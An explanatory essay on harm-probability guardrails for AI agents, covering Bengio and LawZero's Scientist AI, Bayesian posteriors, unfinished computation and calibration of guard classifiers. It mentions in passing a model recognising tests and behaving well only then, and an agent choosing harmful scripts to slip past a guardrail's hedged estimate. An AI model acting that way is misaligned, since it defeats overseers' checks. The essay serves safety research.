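# Harm-probability guardrails and the difference between unfinished computation and genuine uncertainty

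## What is a harm-probability guardrail, and what can be unfinished in it?

A harm-probability guardrail is a safety check on an AI agent, a system that can act (run commands, send messages, spend money) as well as answer questions. Before the agent carries out a proposed action, a second system, the predictor, estimates the probability that the action will cause harm. If the estimate is above a fixed limit, the guardrail blocks the action. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have worked towards such a check since 2023. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, is building an AI system and plans to use it first as a guardrail of this kind.

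The limit applies to a single number, which can arise for different reasons. An estimate of 5% may mean that about one in twenty actions of this kind goes wrong and that the available evidence does not support a better estimate. It may also mean that the evidence already settles the question but the predictor has not worked out the answer.

### The threshold rule

Write a for the action that the agent proposes, x for the context (the state of the machine, the history so far) and D for the data available to the predictor. Harm is an event H that either happens or does not. The predictor estimates P(H | x, a, D), the probability of harm given the context, the action and the data, and the guardrail compares the estimate with a cut-off C:

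refuse a if P(H | x, a, D) > C; otherwise let a through.

With C at 1%, the guardrail refuses an action that scores 5%. With C at 10%, it lets the same action through.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets out this rule formally, along with several stricter ones. The paper places the rule within "guaranteed safe AI", a design that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. The design has a world model, a specification of what counts as unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions against the specification. The guardrail is the verifier. The specification may be written in ordinary language, in which case the predictor's uncertainty has to cover both what the text means and what the action will do.

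The check runs while the agent is working because nobody can test an AI system on every possible input beforehand. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes pre-release tests as spot checks and adds that a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. A run-time guardrail has an easier task in one respect, because it only has to assess the action the agent is about to take.

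The 2024 paper tests the rule in a small simulation. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ones and zeros determines which features add to the reward. Rewards vary randomly around the average that the list implies. If a reward ever exceeds a set level, the machine "explodes" and the game ends, so high reward and harm go together. Over 10,000 games of at most 25 steps, the guardrail that applied the rule above prevented every explosion when C was small and allowed many when C was larger. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list did badly at C = 10%, because the cut-off limits only the risk of each individual action. If an agent takes 25 actions in a row, each with a 10% risk, the probability of an explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

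Other versions use a different number on the left of the comparison. The main results of the 2024 paper use the highest harm probability that any plausible theory gives, and the 2026 version uses how much releasing the output raises the odds of harm compared with withholding it.

### From a blog post to a funded project

In February 2024, Bengio argued in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that, under some conditions, someone could design a provably safe AI if computing power were plentiful. The AI would keep track of every hypothesis still plausible given the data, and could refuse any action that one of them predicts would cause serious harm. The research problem was to approximate this with real machines. The Bayesian-oracle paper followed later that year.

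*Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and the Safe Artificial Intelligence For Humanity team, made the predictor part of a larger proposal. It argued against the race to build general-purpose agents and offered "Scientist AI" instead, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Bengio founded LawZero in Montréal that June to build it. His launch statement, *Introducing LawZero*, describes the guardrail as a way to reduce the risks from other developers' untrusted agents. LawZero started with $30 million from backers including the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

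In mid-2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made the formal argument for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out the conditions under which they expect training to produce a safe predictor. LawZero announced the paper in July with the release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. BetaKit reported the full amount as "secured", but LawZero's wording makes it a maximum. The money is meant to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

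Scientist AI is still being built. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), a promotional book excerpt from November. The evidence for the guardrail is therefore mainly mathematics, argument and trials on toy problems.

### Theories, priors and posteriors

The threshold rule uses a Bayesian probability, which comes from weighing rival explanations of the data, called theories in this literature. Each theory is a complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations and harm. Bengio suggests representing theories as computer programs, since programs can express any computable function.

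Each theory has a prior, the weight it carries before any data come in. Bengio's February 2024 post proposes a prior that favours simplicity, with the weight of a program L bits long proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves it. The posterior is the weight after the data have come in. Bayes' rule gives it, with τ for a theory:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) ÷ [the sum of P(τ′) × P(D | τ′) over every theory τ′].

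Here P(D | τ) is the probability of the observed data under theory τ. Theories that predicted the data well gain weight, and the others lose it. The predictor then computes the harm probability by averaging the chance of harm under each theory, weighted by that theory's posterior.

Suppose an agent wants to restart a server during a storm, at a new site where a power cut in mid-restart would cause damage. On one theory, the local grid is sturdy and fails in 2% of storms; on the other, it is fragile and fails in 20%. Each theory has a prior of one half. The site's log records eight storms and no power cut. The probability of that record is 0.98⁸, about 0.85, if the grid is sturdy, and 0.8⁸, about 0.17, if it is fragile. Bayes' rule then gives posteriors of about 84% for the sturdy-grid theory and 16% for the fragile-grid theory. The harm probability is 0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 20%, or about 5%.

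More storms would shift the weights further. The 2024 paper shows that the posterior concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate, provided that the true theory has a prior above zero and the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. With little data, or with a prior that excludes the true theory, even a perfectly computed posterior can be misleading.

### Why nobody computes the posterior exactly

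The denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum over every theory. With two theories, a pocket calculator can handle it, but the sum quickly becomes too large as theories are added. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of exactly 100 bits, or roughly 10³⁰. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years, and describing a data centre would take far more than 100 bits. Bengio expects data to eliminate theories fast, in general exponentially. But the initial set is infinite, and he concedes that the remaining theories may still be too many to compute with.

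The exploding-machine trial avoided this difficulty. A hidden list of ten ones and zeros allows only 1,024 possibilities, so the researchers could do the Bayesian calculation exactly. The results therefore show how the rule behaves under ideal inference, with no computation left unfinished.

For realistic problems the proposals rely on two substitutes. One is amortised inference, in which developers train a neural network once to output approximate posterior probabilities. Each later question then needs only a quick pass through the network instead of a new sum over theories. Bengio argues that a network can exploit regularities among theories without evaluating each one, and that a bigger network trained for longer gives a better approximation without new data. He and his co-authors cite work on causal graphs and on language models as signs that this is feasible, but in the same paper they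 still list estimating posteriors as an open problem.

The other substitute is sampling, where the predictor draws a limited number of possibilities and averages over them. This takes time at the moment of decision, and precision improves slowly as samples are added. If each sample is one simulated outcome, harm or no harm, and the right answer is 5%, then 100 independent samples leave a typical error of about 2 percentage points. Cutting that error to a tenth takes 10,000 samples. These figures also assume that the samples come from the right distribution, which is hard to ensure.

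The 2026 design combines the two. Its predictor can return the network's immediate estimate or average over sets of intermediate statements that a component called the Explainer proposes. For example, if the question is whether a conjecture follows from some axioms, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. The predictor then assigns probabilities to the steps and may reach a more confident answer than its immediate estimate.

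The target posterior is the probability that exact Bayesian reasoning would give from the prior and all the available data. The computed estimate is the number that the predictor returns. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the target Pₙ and the estimate Q, and state that limited computation restricts how closely Q approximates Pₙ. The target is fixed once the prior, the data and the question are fixed, whether or not anyone can calculate it. Neither quantity is the same as the truth, since even the target can be wrong when data are scarce or the prior is bad.

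Bengio's February 2024 post describes three kinds of error in an approximate posterior. The network may miss a theory that deserves high weight, give weight to a theory that deserves none, or give the right theories slightly inaccurate weights. He regards the first as the serious danger, because sampling from the network will seldom reveal a theory to which it assigns low probability. All three errors concern the weights of theories, but a predictor with the right theories and weights may still not have computed what those theories imply for the action at hand. The formulas in the 2024 paper exclude this problem by taking each theory's harm probability as given.

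### Three sources of doubt

A harm probability strictly between 0 and 1 can reflect three kinds of doubt, and all three apply to the server at the new site.

The first kind of doubt is chance. An engineer who knew for certain that the grid was sturdy would still face a 2% risk in each storm. The formal model of 2026 represents chance with noise variables, which are sources of independent randomness within a theory. Writers on statistics often call this kind of doubt "aleatoric."

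Data can also be missing. Eight storms are too few to show which grid the site has. A longer log, or an inspection of the power lines, would move the estimate from 5% towards either 2% or 20%. This kind of uncertainty is usually called "epistemic".

The third is computation that nobody has carried out. Suppose the predictor's data include the log of eight storms, but the predictor has not yet used it. The predictor would then weight the two theories equally and return 11%, the average of 2% and 20%. The target posterior is still 5%, because the log is part of the data. The six-point difference comes from unfinished computation, and the predictor could remove it without observing another storm.

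For a guardrail, uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from missing data count as one kind, empirical uncertainty, because both would remain after unlimited computation on the available data. Computational uncertainty is the uncertainty that more computation on the same data would remove. Philosophers study the general case as logical uncertainty. The 2026 paper also distinguishes computational uncertainty, which it attributes to limited computational resources, from the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that keeps most statements from being deducible as true or false.

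Bengio sees it as an advantage that the gap between estimate and target closes with more computing power, without additional data. How far it closes in practice depends on how much computing power is available to the guardrail. According to TRT World, Bengio said at LawZero's launch that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That is a demanding standard for a system that has to check every action before it happens.

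### The storm and the script

Two actions bring the contrast to a point.

Action A restarts a server during a storm. This time the site is old, and its long records show that a damaging power cut occurs in 5% of such restarts. Every theory that still has appreciable weight gives that same figure. The predictor's estimate and the target posterior are both 5%, and no amount of further computation on the same data would change either.

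Action B runs a maintenance script. The predictor has the full text of the script and a complete description of the machine, which together determine whether the script deletes the backups. However, the predictor has not traced the script line by line. It has only identified the script's type, and it returns 5% because 5% of scripts of that type delete the backups. The target posterior is either 0 or 100%, because exact Bayesian reasoning includes every logical consequence of the data.

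The 2026 paper allows for cases like B, noting that the target may be exactly 0 or 1 for the output of a piece of code, a proven theorem or any other deductive consequence of the data. It also notes that establishing such consequences can take a lot of computation, and it does not assume that the predictor recognises them. For the script, the predictor returns 5% as a hedge because it has not worked out the answer. The hedge is reasonable, since it reflects a real frequency, but tracing the script would replace it with a number near 0 or 1.

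Calibration, the usual test of a probabilistic predictor, does not detect the difference. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 5% of all the cases it scores at 5% turn out harmful. Bengio and colleagues include calibration in their definition of an honest predictor, one that is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Suppose there are 1,000 scripts of the same type as B, and 50 of them delete the backups. A predictor that scores every script at 5% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that traces them all and scores those 50 close to 100% and the other 950 close to 0. Dividing the group more finely does not improve the predictor's calibration. A good calibration record therefore supports the 5% on the script just as well as the 5% on the storm.

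## Does it matter why a harm probability is uncertain?

Calibration does not distinguish the 5% for the storm from the 5% for the script, so a guardrail might reasonably treat them the same, regardless of why each outcome is uncertain. Standard probability theory does not help decide whether it should, because the theory says the predictor should never give 5% for the script.

### Why exact Bayesian reasoning leaves no room for unfinished work

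The trouble comes from the rule that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The predictor gives probability 1 to its data D, which determine what the script does. It must therefore give the harm H probability 1 if D implies H, and probability 0 if D rules H out. The rule applies even to implications that nobody has worked out yet.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a starker example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

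The usual defence of the rules is a betting argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed between the wars. It treats a probability as a price, so a predictor that gives harm a 5% chance should buy or sell, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the harm occurs. If its prices break the rules, an opponent can assemble a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which the predictor loses money whatever happens. The 5% on the script fails this test because a buyer is certain to gain 95 cents if the script deletes the backups, and a seller is certain to gain 5 cents if it does not.

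However, the opponent has to know whether to buy or sell. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the test implausibly strong. To pass, a predictor must know every logical fact, because an opponent needs only one that it lacks. A predictor can therefore face a sure loss on the script because someone else has finished a calculation, even if it reasoned well in the time it had.

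Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, pointed out in 1967 that to comply fully with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

The difficulty also affects ordinary science. A perfect Bayesian scores every possible theory against all the evidence from the start, so old data can never raise a theory's probability later. Yet astronomers had puzzled over Mercury's orbit for decades when general relativity explained it, and physicists counted those old observations in the new theory's favour. Clark Glymour made this a standing problem for Bayesians in 1980. A predictor faces the same problem if it generates a good theory late or has not yet used its log of eight storms, because its estimate should change even though no new data have arrived.

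### Probabilities that change with thought

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to 1950 and the British statistician I. J. Good. Good let probabilities change through thought alone, and called them "evolving" and later "dynamic". In chess, one of his examples, the rules and the position determine the result under perfect play, but a program's estimate of its chances changes as it searches further ahead. In Good's terms, the 5% on the script is a dynamic probability, and the target posterior is the value it would reach after unlimited thought. Good's idea does not include a rule for what the value should be at each stage, so a chess program that has looked three moves ahead might return 60% or 90%, and either would count as a dynamic probability.

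In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking replaced logical possibility with possibility for a particular person. Something is possible in this sense until that person knows that it is not. The betting argument then applies only to bets that lose in every case the person still considers possible. Before the predictor traces the script, deletion and no deletion are both possible, so it can assign them 5% and 95% without breaking any rule. After the trace, only one outcome is still possible.

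Hacking's version keeps most of ordinary probability without requiring omniscience, but it is very permissive. A predictor that had traced nothing could return 60% for the same script and still satisfy the requirements, as long as it gave 40% to the alternative. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the whole approach has this problem, since waiving the rule until someone proves an implication leaves open what probability to assign before the proof.

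Haim Gaifman took up the problem in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He required a reasoner's probabilities to be consistent only within the limited set of sentences it is actually handling. On this view, a predictor that has read ten lines of a script must give consistent probabilities to statements about those ten lines, but not yet to statements about line 400.

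Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane questioned whether personal probability can express uncertainty about mathematical facts in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). In de Finetti's theory, a probability gets its meaning from the bets a person would accept. A digit of π has only one possible value, so every price except the correct one exposes the person to a certain loss. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a claim about that digit therefore cannot have quite the same meaning as odds on a horse race. If the guardrail's 5% harm probability for the script is not a probability in the standard sense either, theorems about exact posteriors do not automatically apply to it.

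### Logical induction

*Logical Induction*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, offers a stricter test than Hacking's that still allows for ignorance. It still treats probabilities as bets, but limits which opponents can bet against them.

In the logical induction model, a slow process adds to a list of proven theorems each day. Each day, a reasoner also sets a price between $0 and $1 for a ticket on each logical statement, which pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders see the price history and place orders. Each trader must be efficient, which means that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can earn unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.

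One trader in the paper compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation. Because the two are equivalent, the trader buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other. If a large gap kept reappearing forever, the trader would earn without limit, so a market that meets the criterion must eventually close the gap.

The criterion also helps to show when 5% is a defensible price for a script. Suppose a new script arrives every day and 5% of all scripts are harmful. If no efficient method can find a pattern in which ones are harmful, the price settles near 5 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the corresponding result for π. If late digits are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. But if a fast program can trace each script, a trader can run it and buy tickets only on the harmful ones. A market that kept charging 5 cents would lose unlimited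 money to this trader, so in the long run the criterion allows that price only when harmful scripts are hard to predict.

Many other properties follow from the same requirement. A reasoner that meets it becomes well calibrated, learns to assign consistent probabilities to related statements before anyone can prove them, and learns to trust its later estimates more than its present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the requirement, so a computer could in principle run such a reasoner.

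These guarantees hold only in the long run because the criterion forbids only unlimited profit, which takes infinitely many days to earn. Any finite series of bad prices gives a trader only a finite gain, so the first million days of prices could be nonsense and the whole sequence would still satisfy the criterion. A proof that the market eventually learns a pattern therefore does not show that it has learned the pattern by the day an agent proposes a particular script.

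Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of learning are poor and call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It has 12 of the 17 desirable properties they collect from earlier work. The missing ones include efficiency and the ability to concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision, both of which a guardrail needs if it has to check actions at run time.

### The case for treating every 5% alike

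This work offers no practical method, but it makes it plausible that a middling probability can be reasonable even when the data already determine the answer. The case for ignoring the source of the uncertainty builds on this. Suppose someone must make a single decision, with no time for further thought, about an action that nobody chose with the answer in mind. Harm would cost $200,000, and refusing the action would cost $8,000 in delay. The storm restart and the script each have a 5% chance of causing harm, so allowing either one has an expected loss of $10,000. Refusing is cheaper in both cases, whatever the reason for the 5%.

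An operator who treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently wastes money. Suppose the operator distrusts unfinished computation and pays $15,000 each time to avoid a 5% risk from an untraced script. Over 1,000 different scripts, the operator spends $15 million to prevent about 50 harms, which would have cost $10 million. Being lenient towards scripts would also waste money, because the operator would accept risks whose expected losses exceed the cost of avoiding them.

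The 5% on the script is certainly wrong, because the target posterior is either 0 or 100%, whereas the 5% on the storm matches its target. This difference does not help at the moment of decision, since the predictor cannot determine whether its estimate for the script is 5 points too high or 95 points too low.

A standard scoring method also supports the hedge. It squares the gap between the estimate and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. If 5% of a group of scripts are harmful, estimating 5% for every script gives an average squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.05 for an estimate of 0 and 0.25 for an estimate of 50%. No other single estimate gives a lower average.

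The argument that it doesn't matter why a harm probability is uncertain is sound under its assumptions, but these seldom hold for guardrails. This is because a guardrail checks a stream of actions, it can often spend longer computing the probability, and an agent chooses which actions to propose.

### When one fact decides many actions

If the guardrail allows 100 restarts at the old site, in 100 separate storms, and the storms are independent, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If the same script runs once on each of 100 identical machines, it deletes the backups on all of them or on none, so the probability of at least one harm is 5%. The average number of harms is five in both cases.

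The storms and the script differ greatly in their spread around that average. The storms have about a one in ten million chance of causing 20 or more harms, while the script has a 5% chance of causing 100. Which is worse depends on how the damage grows with the number of harms. If a single harm is enough to end the project, the storms are far more dangerous. If the company can rebuild a few lost backups from its other machines but could not survive losing them all, the script is more dangerous.

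If the script runs on one machine after another, an operator who is watching learns from the first run whether the script is harmful and can stop after one harm. The average then falls from five harms to 0.05. The operator learns nothing similar from a storm that passes safely at the old site, because the 5% rate is already known from long records.

Missing data can produce the same pattern as the script. Suppose a server's backup battery comes from a batch in which 5% are defective, and a defective battery damages the server at every restart. Nobody has tested this battery, and reasoning alone can't show whether it is defective. Over 100 restarts, the probability of at least one harm is again 5%, and so is the probability of 100 harms. Conversely, 100 different untraced scripts behave like the 100 storms if their faults are independent. The effect of repetition depends on whether one unknown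 fact decides all the outcomes, not on whether data or computation would reveal that fact.

The new site, with eight storms in its log, falls in between. All the restarts there share one unknown fact, whether the grid is sturdy or fragile, but chance still affects each storm. Weighting the two theories by their posteriors gives about an 89% probability of at least one harm in 100 storms.

| 100 actions, each with a harm estimate of 5% | Average number of harms | Probability of at least one harm | What could improve the estimate |
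|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts in storms at the old site | 5 | 99.4% | Nothing in the example |
| Restarts in storms at the new site | 5 | About 89% | A longer log or an inspection |
| Restarts with one untested battery | 5 | 5% | A test of the battery |
| Runs of one untraced script | 5 | 5% | Tracing the script |
| Runs of 100 different untraced scripts | 5 | 99.4% | Tracing each script |

A cut-off for individual actions cannot distinguish these cases, because each action scores 5%. The earlier figure of 93% for 25 actions with a 10% risk each also depends on the risks being independent. If a single unknown fact decided all 25 outcomes, the probability of at least one harm would be 10%. To limit the total risk over a series of actions, a guardrail would have to account for which actions depend on the same unknown fact.

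### When there is time to think

Only computational uncertainty can be resolved without new data. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast a known program whose output depends on an unseen coin toss with one that computes whether a remote digit of π is odd or even. Thought alone can settle only the second program's output.

This matters in practice for a guardrail. Testing the battery or inspecting the power lines is an action in the world that takes time, may need someone's permission and could carry its own risks. But the predictor can trace the script using data it already has, before anything happens to the backups.

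The predictor cannot get the benefit of a trace by adjusting its estimate in advance. If 5% is a fair summary, a complete trace will raise the estimate to 100% in one case out of twenty and lower it to 0 in the other nineteen, so the average stays at 5%. But the trace improves the decision. In the earlier example, refusing every untraced script costs $8,000 per script. After a trace, the guardrail needs to refuse only one script in twenty, which lowers the average cost to $400, before counting the extra computation. More computation would not produce a similar saving in the storm example.

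Some calculations, however, will not finish in time. The data may settle a question in principle, but a guardrail with one second to decide can do no better than use a frequency. The same applies to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, which is fixed but which nobody has a practical way to compute. Reasoning may also stop partway, and half a trace might move the estimate from 5% to 2% or to 30%. When a guardrail has a deadline, uncertainty it has no time to resolve affects its decision in the same way as missing data.

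### When someone else has finished the calculation

Two parties with identical data can give different answers about the script if only one of them has traced it, which takes more time or skill but no private information. With the storm at the old site, a second party with the same records cannot improve on the 5% estimate. With the battery, a second party could know the answer, but only from a test result that the predictor does not have.

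An estimate of 5% can therefore be right for a group of scripts but wrong for the ones that reach the guardrail. Suppose someone traces all of the 1,000 scripts, 50 of which delete the backups, and submits 100. The share of harmful scripts among those 100 can be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on which ones they choose. A careful developer who discards faulty scripts would bring the share close to 0, and an agent that wanted the backups deleted could raise it to 50%, but the predictor would still score every script at 5%.

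The logical induction criterion gives only weak protection here. It prevents an efficient trader from profiting without limit, but it sets no fixed cap on how much the market can lose before its prices improve. A betting market can recover from a finite loss, but a guardrail may cause the harm it was meant to prevent with a single wrong approval, before it can be corrected.

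## Do unfinished estimates block too much or let too much through?

The plain threshold rule compares one estimate with a cut-off, C, so unfinished computation changes the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of C. When a well-trained predictor has not worked out the answer, it returns the average harm probability for all the cases it cannot tell apart, so the decision depends on which side of C that average falls.

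### Why the best hedge is the group's average

Developers train a predictor by penalising wrong probabilities. The usual penalty for neural networks is log loss. If the predictor gives harm a probability q, the penalty is −ln q when harm occurs and −ln(1 − q) when it does not. Log loss therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily. If harm occurs, the penalty is 0.69 for an estimate of 50%, 4.6 for an estimate of 1%, and infinite for an estimate of 0.

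Suppose a share p of some group of actions is harmful and the predictor cannot distinguish the members, so it has to give them all the same q. Its average penalty is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and positive when q is above p, so the penalty is lowest at q = p. For scripts of which 5% are harmful, the average penalty is 0.199 for an estimate of 5%, compared with 0.240 for an estimate of 1% and 0.292 for an estimate of 20%. If a predictor cannot trace the scripts, training pushes its estimates towards 5%.

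In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) divide a predictor's average penalty into three parts. The division applies to log loss, squared error and every other penalty under which honest probabilities do best on average. The first part, miscalibration, is the penalty for stated probabilities that do not match frequencies. The second, grouping loss, is the penalty for giving the same probability to cases that the predictor's inputs could have separated. The third is the penalty from uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor used its inputs perfectly.

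Under squared error, the 5% estimates for the storm and the script have the same average penalty, and neither penalty includes any miscalibration. The storm's penalty is entirely remaining uncertainty, while the script's is entirely grouping loss, because the script's text and the description of the machine determine the outcome. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe grouping loss as lost information, but here the predictor had the information and had not traced the script.

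After training, developers often correct a predictor's scores with a fixed conversion, such as reporting 7% wherever the network returns 5%. This can remove miscalibration but not grouping loss, because 1,000 scripts with the same score will all get the same new score. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that penalties of this kind split in general into a calibration part and a part for giving different cases the same probability.

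### One hedge, two opposite errors

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 scripts delete the backups, and the predictor scores every script at 5%. With C at 10%, the guardrail lets every script through, including the 50 harmful ones. With C at 2%, it blocks every script, including the 950 safe ones. If the predictor had traced every script, the guardrail would have made no mistakes at either cut-off.

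The guardrail lets the group's harmful members through when the hedge is below the cut-off C, and blocks its safe members when the hedge is above C. If only 5 scripts in 1,000 were harmful, the hedge would be 0.5%, and all five would pass even a cut-off of 1%. If 300 were harmful, the hedge would be 30%, and a cut-off of 10% would block the 700 safe scripts. For routine actions, where harm is rare, the guardrail is more likely to miss a harmful action than to block safe ones.

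A thousand storm restarts at the old site would produce about the same counts, around 50 harms at C = 10% and around 950 needless refusals at C = 2%. But no predictor with the same records could do better, so the operator has to choose between harm and delay. The operator faces that choice with the scripts only because nobody has traced them.

The hedge does limit the harm rate among approved actions. If a predictor is calibrated, at most a share C of the actions that the guardrail approves will turn out harmful, however little the predictor has computed. At C = 10%, the 5% harm rate among the approved scripts is within the limit. That is enough for an operator who only wanted to cap the rate, although the guardrail could have caught all 50 harmful scripts without blocking any safe ones. The cap can fail if someone selects which scripts to submit.

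Partial computation gives results in between. Suppose the predictor checks only whether a script contains a delete command. Of the 200 scripts that do, 45 are harmful, so it gives each a 22.5% probability of harm. Of the 800 that do not, 5 are harmful, so it gives each about 0.6%. At either cut-off, the guardrail blocks 155 safe scripts and lets 5 harmful ones through.

With C at 2%, the quick check lets through five more harms than the pure hedge, which blocked everything. Its decisions are still better overall. At the earlier prices of $8,000 for a refusal and $200,000 for a harm, blocking all 1,000 scripts costs $8 million, while using the quick check costs $2.6 million. So extra computation can be worthwhile even when it makes a guardrail let more harms through.

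Bengio and colleagues include both directions of error among the open problems in their 2024 paper. They ask how to keep a cautious guardrail from massively overestimating harm, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. They also ask how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's errors. Adding a safety margin to every estimate does not work well when the estimates are hedges. A six-point margin raises the 5% estimate for every script to 11%, and a guardrail with C at 10% then blocks the 950 safe scripts along with the 50 harmful ones.

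### When the predictor is falsely confident

A predictor that has not finished its work may also return a wrong probability near 0 or 1. Suppose one skims 1,000 scripts and scores 40 of them at 99%, of which 30 are harmful, and the other 960 at 1%, of which 20 are harmful. The guardrail then lets 20 harmful scripts through and blocks 10 safe ones, whether the cut-off C is 2% or 10%. Changing the cut-off can reverse the error that a hedge causes, but here the cut-off would have to go below 1% or above 99% to change which scripts are blocked.

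Calibration does detect this fault. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. The skimming predictor is too confident in both bins, but its calibration error is only 2 percentage points because most scripts are safe and it scores most of them correctly.

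| How the predictor treats the 1,000 scripts | Harmful scripts let through (C = 10%, C = 2%) | Safe scripts blocked (C = 10%, C = 2%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace, 5% for every script | 50, 0 | 0, 950 | 0 |
| Check for a delete command only | 5, 5 | 155, 155 | 0 |
| Skim and commit to 1% or 99% | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 2 points |
| Complete trace | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The pure hedge therefore has a lower calibration error than the skimming predictor, even though the skimming predictor makes fewer mistakes at both cut-offs. The skimming predictor's error of 2 points would count as excellent for a real classifier, yet it misses 40% of the harmful scripts.

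### Do approximate posteriors hedge?

Tests from the natural sciences show that approximate Bayesian methods can err in either direction. Scientists often have a simulator that generates data from chosen parameters but no formula for inferring parameters from data. Simulation-based inference uses many simulated runs to approximate the posterior over the parameters. These runs add no real-world observations, so having too few means having done too little computation.

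*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested seven such methods on seven problems, including a queue of customers, a predator–prey model and the masses of two colliding black holes. Each method used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations to produce a region that should contain the true parameters with a given probability, such as 95%. The researchers had chosen the true values, so they could count how often the region contained them. A method is overconfident if its 95% regions contain the true values less than 95% of the time.

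Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but using many did not guarantee that it disappeared. Too little computation therefore often made the methods confident where a well-behaved predictor would have been less certain.

Hermans and colleagues found that amortised methods, on which the guardrail proposals rely, tended to be somewhat less overconfident than methods that approximate one posterior at a time. This was true even though using one network for every case can reduce accuracy on any particular case, a loss called the amortisation gap. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped further, although the averages could still be overconfident. Amortised methods are also easier to check, because researchers can test a trained network on thousands of new cases without retraining it.

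The problems were small, with regions computed for at most three parameters, and the researchers assumed that the simulator was correct. Their measure is an average over many cases, so it gives no assurance about a single posterior. As Hermans and colleagues point out, a method that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes the test perfectly, just as it would pass a calibration test. They recommend also measuring how much the method has learned from the data.

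*A Trust Crisis* argues that approximate methods should err on the side of wide regions, because perfect posteriors are unattainable and underconfidence harms science much less than overconfidence. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats the argument. A scientist who keeps some false values open only learns less, but wrongly ruling out the true value may send research in the wrong direction.

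This reasoning does not apply to a guardrail with a plain cut-off. In the example of the server at the new site, the grid fails in either 2% or 20% of storms. Suppose the log showed three power cuts in eight storms. The fragile-grid theory would then have almost all the posterior weight, so the target would be about 20%. A predictor that had not used the log would still weight the theories equally and return 11%. With C at 15%, the guardrail would allow a restart based on this underconfident estimate but block it based on the target. The actual log shows eight storms without a power cut, so the target is 5%. With C at 10%, the same 11% estimate would block a restart that should be allowed. Keeping more theories open makes the plain rule safer only when it raises the average above C. Worst-case bounds work differently because they use the most pessimistic plausible theory instead of the average.

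### How well calibrated are harm classifiers?

Guard classifiers, which label a chatbot's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, are the closest thing in everyday use to a harm-probability guardrail. Many are language models whose score comes from the probabilities they give to "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word. Guard classifiers judge text, whereas the proposed guardrail would have to predict what an action will do. The labels used to test them are also judgements about the text, not records of harm that later occurred.

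Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found considerable overconfidence. Average calibration error ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. For several guards, including two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, most predictions had 90% to 100% confidence.

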